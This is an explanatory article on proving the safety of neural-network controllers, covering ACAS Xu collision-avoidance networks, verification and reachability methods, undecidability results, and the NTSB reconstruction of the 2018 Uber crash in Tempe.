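ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, has to choose between turning left and turning right when another aircraft comes too close. An experimental version uses neural networks to compute a continuous score for each option, then picks the option with the highest score. Since 2017, researchers have used these networks to test methods for proving that a neural controller is safe.

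### From a table of scores to a network

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
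- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

Engineers first stored these scores in a table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version with 120 million states still needed over 2 gigabytes, while older aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the thinned table. In simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network did better than the table on most measures.

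The argmax made training harder because the two best advisories have nearly equal scores in many states, so a small error in either score can change the advisory. Trained with ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other, and the match rate rose to 90–94%.

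The system uses its previous advisory as a memory, which is meant to make successive advisories consistent. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. The last advisory thus helps determine which network runs next. Hysteresis would force the system to keep its choice until the state had moved well past the boundary. In this design, whether the system does so depends on the scores that each network has learned.

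To allow for sensor error, the full system averages each advisory's score over several possible states, weighted by how likely they are, and picks the advisory with the highest average. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, left scores 10 and right scores 0, and in the other the scores are reversed. Flying straight on scores −20 in both. The averages are 5, 5 and −20, so the system turns left or right. If it instead averaged the best actions for the two states, it would fly straight on.

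### Proofs about a single output

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for verifying ReLU networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that it proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property of this kind is that the network commands a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Once a verifier has fixed which ReLU units are off (outputting zero) and which are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) such combinations. Reluplex considers both cases for a unit only when the proof requires it, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

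Such a proof concerns a single evaluation of the network, so it does not show what happens once the aircraft has turned and the network runs again. Researchers still use these properties to compare verification methods. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that the networks violate one of them.

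### Proofs about a whole encounter

A proof that aircraft stay apart has to account for their motion. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on a network's outputs with a calculation of every way an encounter could develop. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe within certain limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed these limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

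Bak and Tran tried to prove that the early ACAS Xu networks prevent near-collisions over their full range of speeds. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

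Their method rounds, or *quantises*, the state before the network receives it. At first they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The search then works backwards:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets. There were 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory.
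3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states for which it gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If the search reaches back to a state where the aircraft are that far apart, a normal encounter can end in a near-collision. The search usually found such an encounter in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding and still found near-collisions.

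In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, so its angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

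The positions of the aircraft had barely changed, but one of the network's inputs had changed by 360 degrees. The output of a network that is continuous in its inputs can therefore still jump as the physical state changes, at a point its designer did not choose. Christensen and colleagues, who saw signs of the same problem in similar networks, suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change gradually around the whole circle. This removes the artificial jump, but the system must still choose between left and right.

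Bak and Tran also checked whether random simulation would have found the fault. About one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision when both aircraft were at the same height, and about one in 21 million when the difference in height was changing. Across 300 million simulations, every near-collision involved an aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

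For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounding is safe. The proof does not cover the original networks, which may give different advisories without rounding. It also checks the distance between aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide near-collision zone in 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method can be extended to continuous time.

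#### A climb that became a descent

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an earlier proof of which advisories are safe in each state. If the network always picks a safe advisory, the aircraft stay apart however long the encounter lasts, so the verifier only has to check individual outputs rather than follow the encounter step by step.

The study applied this method to open-source networks that give vertical advisories. It covered intruders in level flight and every previous advisory except "clear of conflict". The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, but the other six failed. In one case, the system told the aircraft to climb and then to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A near-collision followed six seconds after the second advisory.

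The system reversed its advisory even though it had a record of its previous choice. A rule against reversing would have blocked this advisory, but its designer would also have to prove that the rule never blocks a reversal the aircraft needs. The example does not show that the two advisories had nearly equal scores, because a network can also choose wrongly where it approximates the table poorly.

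### What rounding does and does not guarantee

Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can check them all. Christensen and colleagues use this to build a *safety net*. They run a network at every point on a grid of states, compare its advisory with the original table's, and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. During flight, the system checks these stored corrections before using the network's advisory.

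One safety net was built for a simplified horizontal system and another for a simplified vertical one. The networks alone matched their tables at 99.65% and 97.77% of the grid points, respectively. With the corrections, both systems match at every point and take up 4.8 and 223 megabytes. An advisory took less than 60 microseconds on average on a workstation, and the aircraft needs one per second.

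The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and in flight the system rounds the real state to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has 41 values for each angle. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. The advisory for the rounded state may not suit the real one. A network that matches the table can also still be unsafe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

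Sensor noise can still make the advisory alternate when the true state lies about halfway between two grid points. To include sensor errors of up to ε in a backward search, a verifier would have to treat every advisory the system gives within ε of the true state as possible. This requires a reliable bound on perception error, which safety filters also need.

Bak and Tran report that earlier simulations with errors in sensing and control gave a near-collision probability of about one in 10,000. Those simulations could not show whether the errors or the system itself caused the near-collisions. The backward search assumed perfect sensors, so the near-collisions it found must come from the system.

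### Unlimited time

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) study whether a closed-loop system controlled by a ReLU network ever reaches a given set of states, such as a collision, when the number of steps is unlimited. They prove that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The proof builds a network that runs programs with two counters, each holding a whole number. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The network's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their values after one instruction. Six hidden layers are enough to compute this. The controlled system passes the outputs back as the next inputs. If a "collision" is defined as reaching the program's last line, the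 closed loop reaches one exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will stop.

The network has to act only on the current instruction, even though it is continuous. A function of the line number p that does this for line k is

max(0, p − k + 1) − 2 max(0, p − k) + max(0, p − k − 1).

The function equals 1 when p = k and 0 at every other whole number. It rises and falls gradually between whole numbers, where no line number occurs.

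The theorem rules out a method that works for every network, but not a proof about a particular one, such as the proof for the "do not climb" network. The counters can also grow without limit, whereas a real computer stores numbers of limited size. A controller with a deadline only has to be checked over a fixed number of steps, such as the 20 choices a car makes before it reaches a tree. If the controller is a ReLU network and the car's motion is linear, a verifier can in principle complete this check, although it may take a very large amount of computation.

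Searching for a failure is easier than proving there is none. Schilling and Zimmermann show that for a class of systems that includes those that switch between linear modes, an algorithm can find any reachable failure in finitely many steps. But if the system is safe, the algorithm may run forever.

#### Controllers that score well but never settle

A test that lasts a few seconds and reports an average score can miss a failure that would continue forever. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for such failures in two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They compared deep networks with small networks and with short formulas that imitate a deep network.

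They first searched for the starting states that led to the worst scores. When a run seemed to repeat, they refined it into a closed loop. They then used interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, to prove that an exact loop exists near the calculated one. These loops are stable, so runs that start near one stay near it.

One published formula for controlling the pendulum scored −150 on average, almost the same as the deep network's −149 (higher is better). Cyranka and colleagues then changed only the simulator's numerical method for calculating motion. The deep network's score hardly changed, at −138, but the formula's fell to −703. From many starting states, the pendulum now swung forever without settling upright, and they proved that such loops exist. They also proved that another formula, which they had derived themselves, has a loop of this kind even with the simulator's original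 settings.

The deep networks were more reliable. The loops that Cyranka and colleagues proved to exist for the deep network on the cart were small oscillations. With a smaller time step, their search also found far worse runs for this network, but they could not prove how bad those runs were.

These failures are another reason not to rely on average scores, though they are not necessarily caused by indecision between two actions. A tester can look for them by searching for the worst starting states, running longer tests, and changing the simulator's time step and numerical method. The proofs apply to the simulated equations, so they do not show that a real pendulum would swing forever.

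### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
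| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
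| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The human operator starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Its software had tracked her for more than five seconds but had never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not tell from them that she was crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and had no rule for predicting that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

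Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very rapid change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was expected to take over. No alert sounded when the delay began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the design did not allow the car to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

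If the car had instead braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached the woman at about 18 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond, but this operator was looking down at a phone.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic braking system, which switched off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

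#### Design faults and the continuity theorem

The alternation between "vehicle" and "unknown object" resembles the output of an argmax near a decision boundary, but the timeline gives only the chosen classification at each moment, not how close the alternatives were. Conflicting sensor data could also produce such changes.

Even if the classifications were nearly tied, that did not have to cause a crash. The car had to avoid her whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and her recorded positions showed her moving towards its lane. Software that kept those positions could have predicted her path without settling on a classification. In effect, this software did the opposite of hysteresis, because each change of classification erased her earlier positions.

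The continuity theorem does not explain the one-second delay either, because the delay had a fixed length and ended on schedule. Also, the theorem concerns inputs near a boundary, while these faults could affect any pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk and whose classification kept changing.

Uber could therefore correct the faults whether or not the controller was continuous. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It also phased out the delay, allowed hard braking to make collisions less severe, and kept Volvo's automatic braking on.

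### What accident records can show

Lamport's question whether indecision causes real accidents is hard to answer from accident reports. According to the Tempe report, the woman looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before the impact. The NTSB could not determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed that it would brake. It concluded that drugs had possibly impaired her perception and judgement. It did not consider whether she had hesitated over going on or turning back. There is no evidence that she did, but the available evidence could not have ruled it out.

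Summaries of minor accidents contain even less information. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The type of collision does not show whether the test car hesitated or braked unexpectedly, or had stopped normally, for example at a red light.

To identify indecision in an automated vehicle, an investigator would need the scores of both the chosen and rejected options, and a record of every change of choice. The investigator could then replay the sensor data with small changes to see whether the vehicle's choice reverses, which would show that it was close to a decision boundary. Volvo's simulations similarly varied the woman's walking speed and direction, but to test whether its brakes would have prevented the crash. To show that being close to a decision boundary caused the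 accident, the investigator would also have to establish that committing earlier to either option would have avoided it.
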